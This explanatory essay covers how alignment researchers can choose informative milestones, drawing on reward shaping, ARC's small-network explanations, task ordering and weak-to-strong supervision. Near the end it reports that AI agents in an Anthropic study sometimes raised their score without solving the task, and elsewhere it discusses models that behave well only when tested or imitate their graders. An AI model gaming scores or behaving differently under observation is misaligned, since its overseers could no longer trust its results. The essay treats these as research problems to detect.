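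The proof that Klassen goes through also covers γ below 1. It compares the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action in state s and does the best it can from then on:

value with the extra reward = value without it − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in state s, the action that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result by working out the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies unchanged.

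Research milestones usually resemble the fixed bonus. A researcher gets credit when she publishes a method and seldom loses that credit when the method fails on new questions. A research group could keep a running estimate of its progress and, when a result doesn't hold up, lower the estimate by as much as that result had raised it.

### Rewarding people for intermediate steps

Falk Lieder of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and colleagues found in 2019 that the same mathematics used for reinforcement learning agents could improve people's choices. In their first experiment, 186 people played a game in which they flew a plane between six cities. Each flight earned or lost points, and the round had a one in six chance of ending after each flight. The best route was hard to find because it included losses that were only made up for several flights later.

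Some players saw only the real points, while others saw points that Lieder's team had adjusted. One adjustment added 50 points for any flight that brought the plane closer to the most profitable city, with no penalty for flying away from it. This repeated Randløv and Alstrøm's mistake and made a bad shortcut look better than the best route. Players who saw these points did no better than those who saw only the real ones. The other two adjustments were potential-based. One took Φ from an exact calculation of each city's long-term value, and the other from a rough measure of each city's distance from the most profitable one.

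Players without help lost a median of 18.75 of the game's real points per round, while those with the exact Φ gained a median of 5. The rough Φ also helped, but less. An imperfect estimate of the remaining distance can therefore still be useful, at least if it measures distance to the right goal.

Another experiment gave people a to-do list of five tedious writing assignments and offered a $20 bonus for finishing all of them within ten days. Among people who saw points reflecting how much closer each assignment brought them to the bonus, 85% finished all five, compared with 56% of those who saw no points or the same number for every assignment. Nearly all of the benefit came from getting people to finish the first assignment, since about 95% of those who did so completed the rest, with or without the points.

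The last experiment is closest to the researcher's situation. People had ten assignments, five for a project worth $20 and five for a project worth $1. The two projects took about equally long.

| Points for each assignment | Share of people who worked on the $1 project |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| In proportion to its length | 42% |
| Based on what it contributed to the person's earnings | 11% |

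The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be due to chance, but the points based on contribution clearly kept people away from the poor project. It isn't clear that they got more people to finish the good one, which 42% did, compared with 35% of those who saw no points. Lieder's team thought ten assignments might have been too many for the experiment to detect a difference.

Related research at the institute found that well-chosen points got more people to try a difficult but more efficient skill and to persist through early failures. An alignment researcher might need that kind of help to start an experiment that won't produce results for a year. But Lieder's team could work out the right points only because it had set the payoffs itself, so it knew which project was worth $20.

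### What the theorem leaves open

Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for any Φ, even a badly chosen one. It guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that an agent will find that policy quickly, or that a person with limited time will find it at all. A short-sighted learner follows the next reward, so a bad Φ can mislead it for a long time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that studies have reported faster learning with potential-based rewards, but typically in grid worlds and other small systems. Most successful robotics work has used simpler rewards that lack the theorem's guarantee.

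The ideal Φ would score each state by the total reward the best policy could earn from there. The right step would then always bring the highest immediate reward, so nobody would have to plan ahead. But a designer who could write down that Φ would already have solved the problem, so in practice designers estimate it.

One of Ng and colleagues' test problems shows what a good estimate requires. An agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their first estimate was

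Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) ÷ 5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 20, Φ starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag, to −2 after the fourth. Counting flags works well as a measure of progress here because the designer knows how many there are, what order they come in, and that the goal lies just beyond the last one.

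An alignment researcher doesn't know how many milestones there are, or whether the one she has just reached leads toward solving the original problem. She could give each of her six wins 4 points, but she would be basing the scores only on her hope that the wins bring her closer to a solution.

The theorem also assumes that the task runs to completion. If γ is 1, someone who stops halfway keeps the Φ she has built up, because no later step takes it away. If a three-year grant ends in state C, the researcher keeps 6 points for looking promising. A funder who decides the reward at that point is relying entirely on Φ, so any error in Φ becomes an error in the reward.

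### Simplifying without removing the hard part

A researcher who can't tell how far she is from solving a problem can still choose milestones that contain its main difficulty. In 2015 Nate Soares explained how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to do this. Its researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". From the answers, they picked problems that they could start on mathematically, that other AI researchers were unlikely to solve in their ordinary work, and that people could not safely leave to an AI system.

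Soares's main example starts with a Jupiter-sized computer and the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which involves no human values. Diamond here means carbon atoms that are each bound to four others. These assumptions remove almost every practical obstacle, but Soares pointed out that still nobody could write the program.

Computer scientists know, in principle, how to write a program that gets a high score from a sealed box. It can try every possible hypothesis about how the box works, discard those that don't fit what it has seen, and choose the actions that the rest predict will score well. It can do this without identifying what any hypothesis is about. But no box gives out a score for diamond. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after that model changed to include the smaller particles that atoms are made of,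 and a bigger computer doesn't help with either task.

Soares compared this with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly if it had time to search every line of play. It took almost half a century more for a machine to beat the world champion. That machine didn't search every line, but people knew by then what they were approximating. Soares thought the diamond problem had not reached the point chess reached in 1950.

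The researcher with her two models simplified the problem by giving herself the answer key, which kept the realism but removed the hard part. Soares would have her give up the realism instead. She could use a tiny invented world and a student model simple enough to write out by hand, as long as nobody in the experiment could look up the answers. If she still didn't know how to proceed, she would have found a version of the hard part small enough to work on.

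In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, John Wentworth suggests that the hard parts of a problem are the few constraints people keep running into when they try naive ideas, and have no idea how to get past. A problem that looks fairly solvable probably isn't one of the hard parts.

A reader of Soares's post *MIRI's Approach* on the forum LessWrong thought MIRI was making things unnecessarily difficult. He suggested testing AI systems while they were still about as capable as children, and carrying the safest designs forward as the systems became more capable. Soares agreed that testing was essential but doubted it would be enough. He gave an example from 2002, when two researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that worked as a radio, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested their designs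 on a simulated board, they would probably have left radio waves out of the simulation and never discovered that this could happen.

Soares acknowledged that the controversial part of his argument was that his question leads to problems whose solutions will be useful for AI systems of any design. He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later came to think that their alignment research had failed. They may still have chosen the right problems, because a milestone that keeps the hard part may well be out of reach. But their experience means that Soares's question is little help to someone who needs a steady supply of small wins.

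### Explaining very small networks

The Alignment Research Center has found a milestone that keeps a hard part of the original problem but still allows some success. In 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of neural networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with billions in large language models. The networks do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, and the challenge is to explain why they do them well.

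An explanation of a network can feel convincing without being complete, so ARC devised a way to measure how good an explanation is. A good explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, without running it on any examples. ARC compares this estimate with the usual one, made by running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. The explanation passes if the average squared error of its estimate is no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computing.

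This is a demanding standard because sampling is cheap and accurate. One of the networks finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. For a sample of 10,000 inputs,

typical error = √(0.953 × 0.047 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation that uses as much computing as those 10,000 runs has to get at least that close. It also has to do so on average over many versions of the network, since a single estimate could be close by luck.

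| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not yet good enough to compete with sampling |

ARC's researchers worked out what five of the 16 internal units do in the network with 432 parameters, and found that one of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They then used the same idea to build by hand a larger network that is right 99% of the time. Each of these results is a small win and must have felt like progress. But ARC still regards its explanation of the smaller network as incomplete, because nobody has been able to turn it into a good estimate of that network's accuracy.

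Beating sampling matters for alignment because sampling can miss rare failures, and because a model might behave well whenever someone tests it. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes a plan to find explanations of how networks behave and use them to detect and correct misalignment. Jacob Hilton, also at ARC, calls beating sampling a "practical intermediate target" in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026).

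ARC would learn at least as much from failing this milestone as from passing it. Language models can easily do the jobs these networks do, so a method that can't explain 432 parameters is very unlikely to explain billions. To use invented numbers, suppose a method that would eventually work on large models has a 90% chance of passing, and one that wouldn't has a 20% chance. If ARC starts by giving a method a 20% chance of eventually working, a pass raises that to 53% and a failure lowers it to 3%. For the researcher with her two models, an easy win only raised the estimate from 20% to 22%.

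A pass would still leave plenty of doubt. ARC explained its smallest network by dividing the possible inputs into regions and checking them one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially as a network performs more steps, so this approach can't work on large models. ARC wants an automatic method that scales, and it describes its analysis of these networks as mainly a warm-up.

OpenAI simplifies the problem differently. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training language models in which the vast majority of connections are zero, so that people can follow what each part does. This removes much of the tangle that makes ordinary networks hard to understand, whereas ARC keeps the tangle and makes the network smaller. The technique can't itself scale to the most capable systems, but *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends it on the grounds that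 people may find patterns in sparse models that recur in other networks and make those easier to study. OpenAI's results would then be useful for the target too, but only if the patterns do recur, and ARC's approach doesn't depend on that.

### Methods with a known ceiling

Even a milestone on the right problem can mislead if the method used to reach it can't solve the full problem. The twin prime conjecture provides an unusually clear example from mathematics. It says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Until 2013, nobody had proved even that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number.

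| Result | Infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most |
|---|---|
| Yitang Zhang, 2013 | 70,000,000 |
| Polymath, an online collaboration, 2013 | 4,680 |
| James Maynard, 2013 | 600 |
| Polymath, 2014 | 246 |
| Polymath, if an unproved conjecture is true | 6 |
| Twin prime conjecture | 2 |

In about a year, mathematicians closed more than 99.999% of the distance between Zhang's bound and 2. If people's feelings depend on how fast a gap is closing, this must have been exhilarating. But the experts knew that refining these methods could not prove the twin prime conjecture.

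The methods are based on sieves, which estimate how many primes a set contains by removing multiples of small primes. In the 1940s Atle Selberg noticed that sieves can barely distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors, which include all the primes, from numbers with an even number, which include none. A sieve therefore can't prove that the first set contains primes, because the same argument would show that the second set does too. Mathematicians call this the parity problem.

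Zhang, Maynard and Polymath partly avoided the problem by looking at several numbers at once and showing that at least two of them must be prime, without identifying which two. Applied to n, n + 2 and n + 6, this gives a gap of at most 6. If they used only n and n + 2, they would have to show that both are prime. Polymath adapted Selberg's argument to show that sieves alone cannot lower the bound below 6.

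The bounds were a great achievement, whether or not 246 is close to 2. But someone trying to prove the twin prime conjecture would learn more from a method that overcame the parity problem, even on a question that looked less similar. John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec had already done this in the 1990s, when they combined a sieve with other information to prove that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴. Their result doesn't lower the bound on prime gaps, but it shows that the parity problem can sometimes be overcome.

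Complexity theory has a similar barrier, called relativisation. In 1975 three computer scientists showed that certain kinds of argument can't settle whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A commenter on Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* pointed out that this rules out proofs that treat algorithms as black boxes, and took it as support for Wentworth's advice to study the inside of AI models as well as their behaviour. He also asked what to do if the hard part of alignment turns out to be impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is, since people often learn from impossibility results that they need to frame the problem differently.

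Nobody has proved a barrier like these for most alignment methods, but a researcher can look for one as Selberg did, by imagining two cases that her method can't tell apart. Suppose one student model has learned to give true answers, and another has learned to give whatever answers the people who wrote the answer key would believe. Both models get the same score on the questions where the key is correct, so she can't tell from that score which one she has trained, even if it rises to 100%.

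She can see this ceiling before running another experiment, and it suggests a better milestone than four new sets of questions. She could train one small model of each kind, give them to a colleague without saying which is which, and see whether the colleague can identify each one.

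## Ordering the work and keeping people motivated

The blind test with a colleague is a better milestone for the researcher with two models, but suppose her plan also requires her to confirm that her training method works on new questions and to rewrite her code for larger models. She can do these jobs in any order, and the plan fails if any one of them fails. She may be tempted to start with the ones she knows she can finish.

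### Why easy parts give little information

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used to work through his projects from the easiest part to the hardest. He often finished the easy parts, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to abandon the plan. For example, he might spend a while making sure an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, then realise it wasn't flexible enough for realistic problems. The new plan usually needed different easy parts too, so he had wasted most of his earlier work.

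A small example shows what this order costs. Suppose a project has two tasks that take ten days each, one safe, with a 90% chance of success, and one risky, with a 30% chance. The researcher needs both to succeed, and she stops if the first one fails. She always spends ten days on the first task, but she starts the second only if the first has worked:

expected days, safe task first = 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

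expected days, risky task first = 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13

| | Safe task first | Risky task first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length of the project | 19 days | 13 days |
| Chance that both tasks succeed | 27% | 27% |
| Chance of a win after ten days | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of completing the project after that win | 30% | 90% |

The order makes no difference to whether she succeeds. It only affects how long she takes to find out that she won't.

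If she starts with the safe task, she will probably have a win after ten days, but that win raises her chance of completing the project only from 27% to 30%. A win on the risky task raises it from 27% to 90%. Out of 100 projects like this one, 73 fail, and if she does the safe task first, she gets a win in 63 of those 73 before they fail.

### Steinhardt's rule

Steinhardt recommends starting with the parts of a project that give the most information per unit of time, rather than simply the hardest parts, because a task can feel hard when it is likely to fail or when it takes a long time. He compares a long, tricky calculation of a familiar kind, which takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, with an unfamiliar task that takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Starting with the calculation saves an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 hours, because he can skip the 2-hour task if the calculation fails.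 Starting with the unfamiliar task saves an average of 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 hours.

For tasks that succeed or fail only at the end, a short calculation gives the exact order. Let t be the time a task takes and p its chance of success. Doing A before B takes t(A) + p(A) × t(B) on average, and doing B before A takes t(B) + p(B) × t(A). Rearranging shows that A should go first if

t(A) ÷ (1 − p(A)) < t(B) ÷ (1 − p(B))

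So she should start with the task that has the lowest t ÷ (1 − p). In the two-task example, this is 10 ÷ 0.7, or about 14, for the risky task and 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100, for the safe one. Sorting by this number also gives the best order for more than two tasks, because swapping two neighbouring tasks doesn't change the expected time spent on any of the others. Steinhardt thought that finding this order would require comparing every possible one.

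Sometimes the easy task should go first. In another of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The formula gives 5 for the easy task and about 6.7 for the hard one, and the task with the lower number goes first. If every task is equally likely to succeed, the shortest should go first.

Steinhardt also offers a version for tasks that can fail at any moment. It puts the task with the highest failure rate first:

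failure rate = ln(1 ÷ p) ÷ t

By this measure the hard task in the last example comes first, at 0.23 failures per hour against 0.21. Real tasks probably fall between the two versions. When the versions disagree, the choice usually makes little difference.

### When the rule applies

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but an easy task can teach someone how to do a harder one. In the two-task example, starting with the risky task takes about 48 days of work per completed project. Starting with the safe task would do as well only if the practice raised her chance of succeeding at the risky task from 30% to about 44%. An improvement that large is plausible for a beginner, but less so for someone who has already had six wins with the same two models.

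The formula also assumes that she knows the chances. Steinhardt made up the numbers in his examples and sorts real tasks into rough categories of likelihood. Rough estimates are often enough. When two tasks take equally long, for example, she only needs to know which is more likely to fail.

The weakest assumption is that she stops at the first failure. If she does the other task anyway, the project takes 20 days in either order, so starting with the risky task saves no time. She might have a good reason to continue if the safe task is useful by itself, for example if it produces a tool that other researchers need.

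Steinhardt reports that he made little research progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then completed a project every four months on average. He made other changes at the same time, so this is weak evidence about how much the ordering helped.

### Finding out without finishing

The formula can give the researcher an unwelcome answer. Suppose the full experiment without an answer key takes a year and has a 10% chance of success, while another run with the answer key takes a month and has a 90% chance. The formula gives about 13 for the full experiment and 10 for the run with the answer key, so she should do the run with the answer key first.

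She can avoid this by looking for a quicker way to learn whether the hard part is possible. Steinhardt calls this de-risking, and advises doing it for every part of a project before completing any of them. If a project needs a large dataset that is slow to prepare, for instance, he would download a few thousand examples, read some and calculate some simple statistics before preparing the rest.

The blind test could do the same for her year-long experiment. If it takes a month and has a 40% chance of success, it scores about 1.7 on the formula, well ahead of both other jobs. If her colleague can't tell the small models apart, she has little reason to spend a year trying to do it with larger ones.

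Steinhardt also recommends building a prototype that cheats on one difficult component by using information the finished system won't have. This shows how well the system could work if that component were perfect. But he warns that cheating on the component that causes most of the uncertainty can be counterproductive, and suggests cheating on everything else instead. The researcher's answer key is a cheat on that component. If she followed this advice, she would simplify everything else and work without the key, as in Soares's approach.

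### The monkey and the pedestal

People often do the easy part first even when they know better. *Tackle the Monkey First* (Teller, 2016) explains this with a project to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Astro Teller runs X, the laboratory where Google's parent company tries out very ambitious technologies. He thinks the team should spend no time on the pedestal, but he expects at least a few people to start by building a really good one, because the boss will eventually ask how things are going and they will want something to show besides reasons why it is hard to teach a monkey to talk.

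X's Foghorn team had found a way to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. According to Teller, the core technology was relatively straightforward, and the urgent question was whether the fuel could compete on price. X would stop investing unless the team could show that this was possible within five years. The team eventually ended its own project so X could spend the money on ideas with a better chance of succeeding soon.

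Teller was describing his own organisation, and he gives no figures on how its projects compare with those elsewhere. His explanation is plausible, though, and it moves some of the responsibility from researchers to the people who judge them. A researcher who reports a failed attempt at the hard part has to trust her boss to value it more than a finished pedestal. Teller says managers need a long time and a lot of care to build that trust.

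### The objection from motivation

Starting with the risky task is efficient, but it takes away most of the early wins. On their best days, people report progress in meaningful work more often than anything else, so a researcher who works in this order may become discouraged and give up. If the two-task example describes all her projects and she works 260 days a year, her average year looks like this.

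| | Safe task first | Risky task first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16 | 11 |
| Projects completed | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Projects that fail | 10 | 15 |

She completes more projects by starting with the risky tasks, but she has fewer wins along the way and 50% more failures. If discouragement took up about a third of her working time, she would lose the whole advantage, and she would lose much more if it made her leave the field.

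Some evidence suggests that early wins help people finish. Brown and Lahey (2014), in *Small Victories*, gave 91 people half an hour to retype 150 strings of random characters split into five columns. Some people worked from the shortest column to the longest, some worked from the longest to the shortest, and others had five equal columns.

| Order of the columns | Share who finished in time |
|---|---|
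| Shortest to longest | 71% |
| All equal | 58% |
| Longest to shortest | 48% |

People who started with the shortest column were also about 1.4 seconds faster per string than those who started with the longest. The difference in how many people finished is less certain, because it passed only a lenient statistical test. In a second study, Brown and Lahey let 70 people choose an order, and only 16 began with the shortest column.

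The participants in Brown and Lahey's experiment all knew they could type the strings, so they had nothing to learn from doing one column before another. Brown and Lahey were interested in debt, where some advisers recommend paying off the smallest debt first for a quick win. They concluded that this makes sense only when interest rates are similar, because otherwise the extra interest outweighs the gain in motivation. Similarly, when research tasks are about equally likely to succeed, starting with the shortest gives a researcher both an early win and the most information. She has to choose between the two only when some tasks are much riskier than others.

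Other experiments suggest that people overestimate how much an easy start helps. In *To build efficacy, eat the frog first*, Habbert and Schroeder asked people to imagine completing three sets of word analogies. Most preferred to go from easy to hard, and on average people expected that order to leave them more confident. But when 327 other people did the analogies, those who went from hard to easy rated their ability at 6.1 out of 10 at the end, compared with 4.6 for those who went from easy to hard, even though both groups got about the same number of answers right. When people filled in job applications instead, the order made no meaningful difference.

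This only partly answers the objection. People felt capable because they finished with something easy, but a researcher who stops when the risky task fails never reaches the easy one. The hard set of analogies also took minutes, whereas the hard part of an alignment project can take months.

She could compromise by reserving one day a week for work that she is almost sure to finish. In the example, even if those days contributed nothing to her projects, she would still complete about 4.3 a year, down from 5.4 but more than the 3.7 she gets from starting with the safe tasks.

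### Counting what she has ruled out

If the risky task fails, a good argument that the approach can't work is still a small win in Weick's sense, and it stays useful because nobody has to try that approach again.

Steinhardt sets a high standard for ruling out an idea. A failed experiment may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out the idea, so he asks why it failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. He once spent months on several approaches before noticing that they all had the same flaw, although he had seen enough to work this out within a couple of weeks. Losing enthusiasm for an idea doesn't rule it out either. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it can't work, and if he can't show this, he often becomes more optimistic.

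The reason matters because it can rule out many plans at once. If a plan has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, it has 1,000 possible versions. One failed experiment rules out one version, while an argument that a particular way of doing the first step can't work rules out 100. The researcher already has such an argument. Her score can't distinguish a truthful model from one that imitates the people who wrote the answer key, so she can rule out every plan that relies on it to do so.

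Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on the hard problems of alignment for about a decade, advises newcomers to play a game called Builder/Breaker in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025, written as tsvibt). Players propose a design for a safe and useful AI system, then look for the fundamental reason it would fail. He says newcomers should break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those along with others from the literature. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

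Benson-Tilsen wants beginners to work mainly on complete proposals. He warns that someone who studies only components won't learn about "shell games", in which the difficulty keeps moving to a part that nobody is examining. After each failure, he wants people to try a sweeping conclusion, such as that no proposal can work without a certain feature, and then argue against it. He also wants them to notice when they are hoping an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding.

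Benson-Tilsen's advice on motivation is more cautious. Outsiders struggle to judge progress on the hardest problems, so people who work on them tend to get less funding and fewer jobs and mentors. He suggests also doing some work that others can easily recognise, and always keeping a way out. He would rather people openly decide that the sacrifice is too great than take a related job and persuade themselves that it addresses the hard part.

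He wrote the advice in a day and warns that he gives no evidence for it and that others in the field disagree. He doesn't know whether his mentoring has helped anyone. He also has an unusually strict idea of what counts as the hard part. In the comments he compared most leading alignment research to trying to reach the moon from ancient Greece by drawing better sketches of it, though he thinks some of this research is valuable for making the risks easier to see.

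Researchers who count broken proposals as progress can keep getting easy wins by attacking weak ones. A broken proposal is worth counting if someone competent expected it to work, or if the reason it failed also rules out other proposals. Nobody seems to have tested whether counting failures this way keeps researchers motivated. It might if a researcher comes to see her goal as reducing the number of untested approaches.

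### Whether keeping track helps

Research on progress monitoring (regularly checking how far one has got towards a goal) gives some guidance on keeping such a count. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants in total. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress and compared them with others who monitored it less, differently or not at all.

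The programmes improved progress towards the goal by 0.40 standard deviations, so the average participant did better than about 66% of the comparison group. Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, and adjusting for this reduced the effect to 0.19, which would put the average participant ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. Harkin and colleagues thought the adjustment probably overcorrected.

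| How people monitored their progress | Effect on reaching the goal, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| In public | 0.55 |
| In private, but reported to someone | 0.47 |
| In private, and told nobody | 0.19 |
| With a physical record | 0.43 |
| Without a physical record | 0.29 |

These comparisons are between different experiments, so other features of the programmes could explain part of the differences. Harkin and colleagues suggest that people tend to avoid bad news about their progress and find it harder to ignore once they have written it down.

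The effect also depended on what people monitored. Those who tracked their behaviour, such as what they ate, changed it a good deal (0.79), but this had no reliable effect on outcomes such as their weight (0.14). Those who tracked outcomes improved them (0.62) without reliably changing any particular behaviour (0.17). Monitoring can also backfire. In one experiment that Harkin and colleagues describe, people who carried a meter to monitor their sun exposure spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn.

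Almost none of this research concerned goals like hers. All but one of the 138 experiments were about health, and in the other one people tracked how they spent their time. Someone who wants to lose weight can step on a scale, but the researcher has no such measure for her target problem. If the results apply to her at all, they suggest that counting her experiments would lead her to run more of them, but not necessarily bring her closer to the target.

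### Two records and a stopping rule

She can deal with this by keeping two records. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, but it is cheap to try.

The first is a record of completed work. She lists every experiment she finishes, every tool she builds and every approach she rules out, however small. She can read it when she feels like giving up and use it to show her funder that she has been working. It shouldn't influence her estimate of how close she is to the target.

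The second is a record of evidence. It lists the claims that must be true for her work to help with the target, and her current estimate of each one's probability. Before each experiment, she writes down the likelihood ratios of a good and a bad result, and afterwards she updates the estimate. If a result later fails to hold up, she undoes that update. She should use this record, not the first, to choose her next task, and show it to a colleague who can challenge her numbers.

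Before she starts a project, she also writes down which result would end it and by what date. For the blind test, she could give her colleague ten pairs of small models and commit to dropping the method unless the colleague identifies the truthful model in at least nine pairs within three months. A colleague who was guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, while one using a method that is right 95% of the time would succeed about 91% of the time.

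Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the method is that good, and that otherwise it is no better than guessing.

| Event | Record of completed work | Chance that the method can tell the models apart |
|---|---|---|
| Her score rises on a new set of questions | One experiment | 20%, unchanged |
| Her colleague gets nine or ten pairs right | One blind test | Rises from 20% to 96% |
| Her colleague gets eight or fewer right | One blind test, and one method ruled out | Falls from 20% to 2%, and she stops |

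Each event adds at least one line to the first record, so she always has something to show for her time. Her funder can make it easier for her to stop by promising to pay the rest of the grant if she ends the project for the reason she wrote down.

She has to choose the number in advance because eight out of ten would look encouraging. She could think of reasons why the two misses didn't count, and another month of work might well seem justified. If she wrote down nine and her colleague gets eight, she drops the method and moves on to the next one.

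## Checking whether a success carries over to harder conditions

Suppose the colleague picks out the truthful model in nine of ten pairs of small models. The researcher's method then probably works on small models like those, but she still doesn't know whether it would work on larger models, on other kinds of question, or with a teacher that makes different mistakes. A method transfers if it keeps succeeding as conditions get closer to the target problem, and she can test much of this. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic are useful examples, because one began with an experiment much like hers and then tested whether its success carried over to harder conditions.

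### Weak-to-strong supervision

The researcher's experiment with two models is an example of weak-to-strong supervision, which uses a weaker model's judgements to train a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They hoped that the stronger model, the student, would already have learned a good deal about the task, so the weaker teacher would only have to bring this knowledge out. The danger is that the student learns to copy the teacher, including its mistakes.

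The experiment needs three scores on the same test. "Weak" is the teacher's score, "method" is the student's score after training on the teacher's judgements, and "ceiling" is the score the same student gets after training on the correct answers. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, combines them:

PGR = (method − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula. To take invented numbers, suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method brings the student to 79.4%:

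PGR = (79.4 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 19.4 ÷ 20 = 0.97

A PGR of 0 means the student did only as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. A negative PGR means it did worse than its teacher.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap was. A one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points. Calculating PGR also requires an answer key, which the target problem lacks.

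None of the methods Burns and colleagues tried worked consistently across tasks. On language tasks, with GPT-4 as the student and a model about as capable as GPT-2 as the teacher, plain training on the teacher's judgements typically recovered about half of the gap. They raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for sticking to its own confident answers. But on the task closest to alignment practice, predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, plain training usually recovered only about 10%. Training a chain of models, each larger than the last, helped with chess puzzles but not with the preference task.

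"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two ways in which its set-up might be easier than the target problem. First, a future model may be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could copy its human teachers' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Second, GPT-4 had probably read human writing related to many of the test questions. A superhuman model might know things that no person has written down, and this knowledge could be harder to bring out.

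### Nine AI agents on the same problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with about half a billion and four billion parameters. The models' task was to choose the better of two chat answers, much like the task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap. Wen and colleagues chose small models partly so that each training run would take less than two hours.

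Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or weighting some training examples more than others. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. To score a method, an agent sent the student's answers to a server, which held the answer key and sent back a PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents sometimes raised the score without solving the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team disqualified the entries it caught.

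The comparison favored the agents. Two people working 12 hours a day would have put in 168 hours that week, about a fifth of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Still, the agents closed almost three quarters of the gap in five days, and the people had barely improved the score in a week. Anyone monitoring the score would have had good reason to feel that research on the problem was making progress.

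### Following the result outward

Wen and colleagues calculated PGR on questions they had kept out of the training data. Some came from the same datasets as the training questions and some from different ones, so the 0.97 already includes some transfer. But the agents could ask the server for a score as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods on the test questions.

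Repeated testing can raise the best score even if no method improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and that luck shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 150 will score about 72.6% on average. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, its PGR would be 0.63 instead of the true 0.50. Luck of this size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it is a reason to test the winner again on something the agents never saw.

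Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task and tested them on mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings for the new tasks but not to change the methods. They also tried a third method, EM Posterior, on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

| Test | Idea | Result |
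|---|---|---|
| Held-out chat questions | Best-scoring | PGR of 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Best-scoring | PGR of 0.94 |
| Mathematics | Runner-up | PGR of 0.75 |
| Coding | Best-scoring | PGR of 0.47 |
| Coding | Runner-up | Made matters worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4, production training | EM Posterior (PGR of 0.78 on chat) | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

The best-scoring idea transferred almost completely to mathematics, which is good evidence that the agents had found more than a quirk of the chat questions. It was about half as effective on coding. The runner-up failed on coding because it relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

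EM Posterior also relies on the student's own predictions. It prompts the untrained student several times to choose the better of two answers, varying the wording and presenting the answers in both orders. It uses these replies to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each question. It then combines the teacher's judgement with the student's prediction into a corrected label, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats the process with the student's new predictions.

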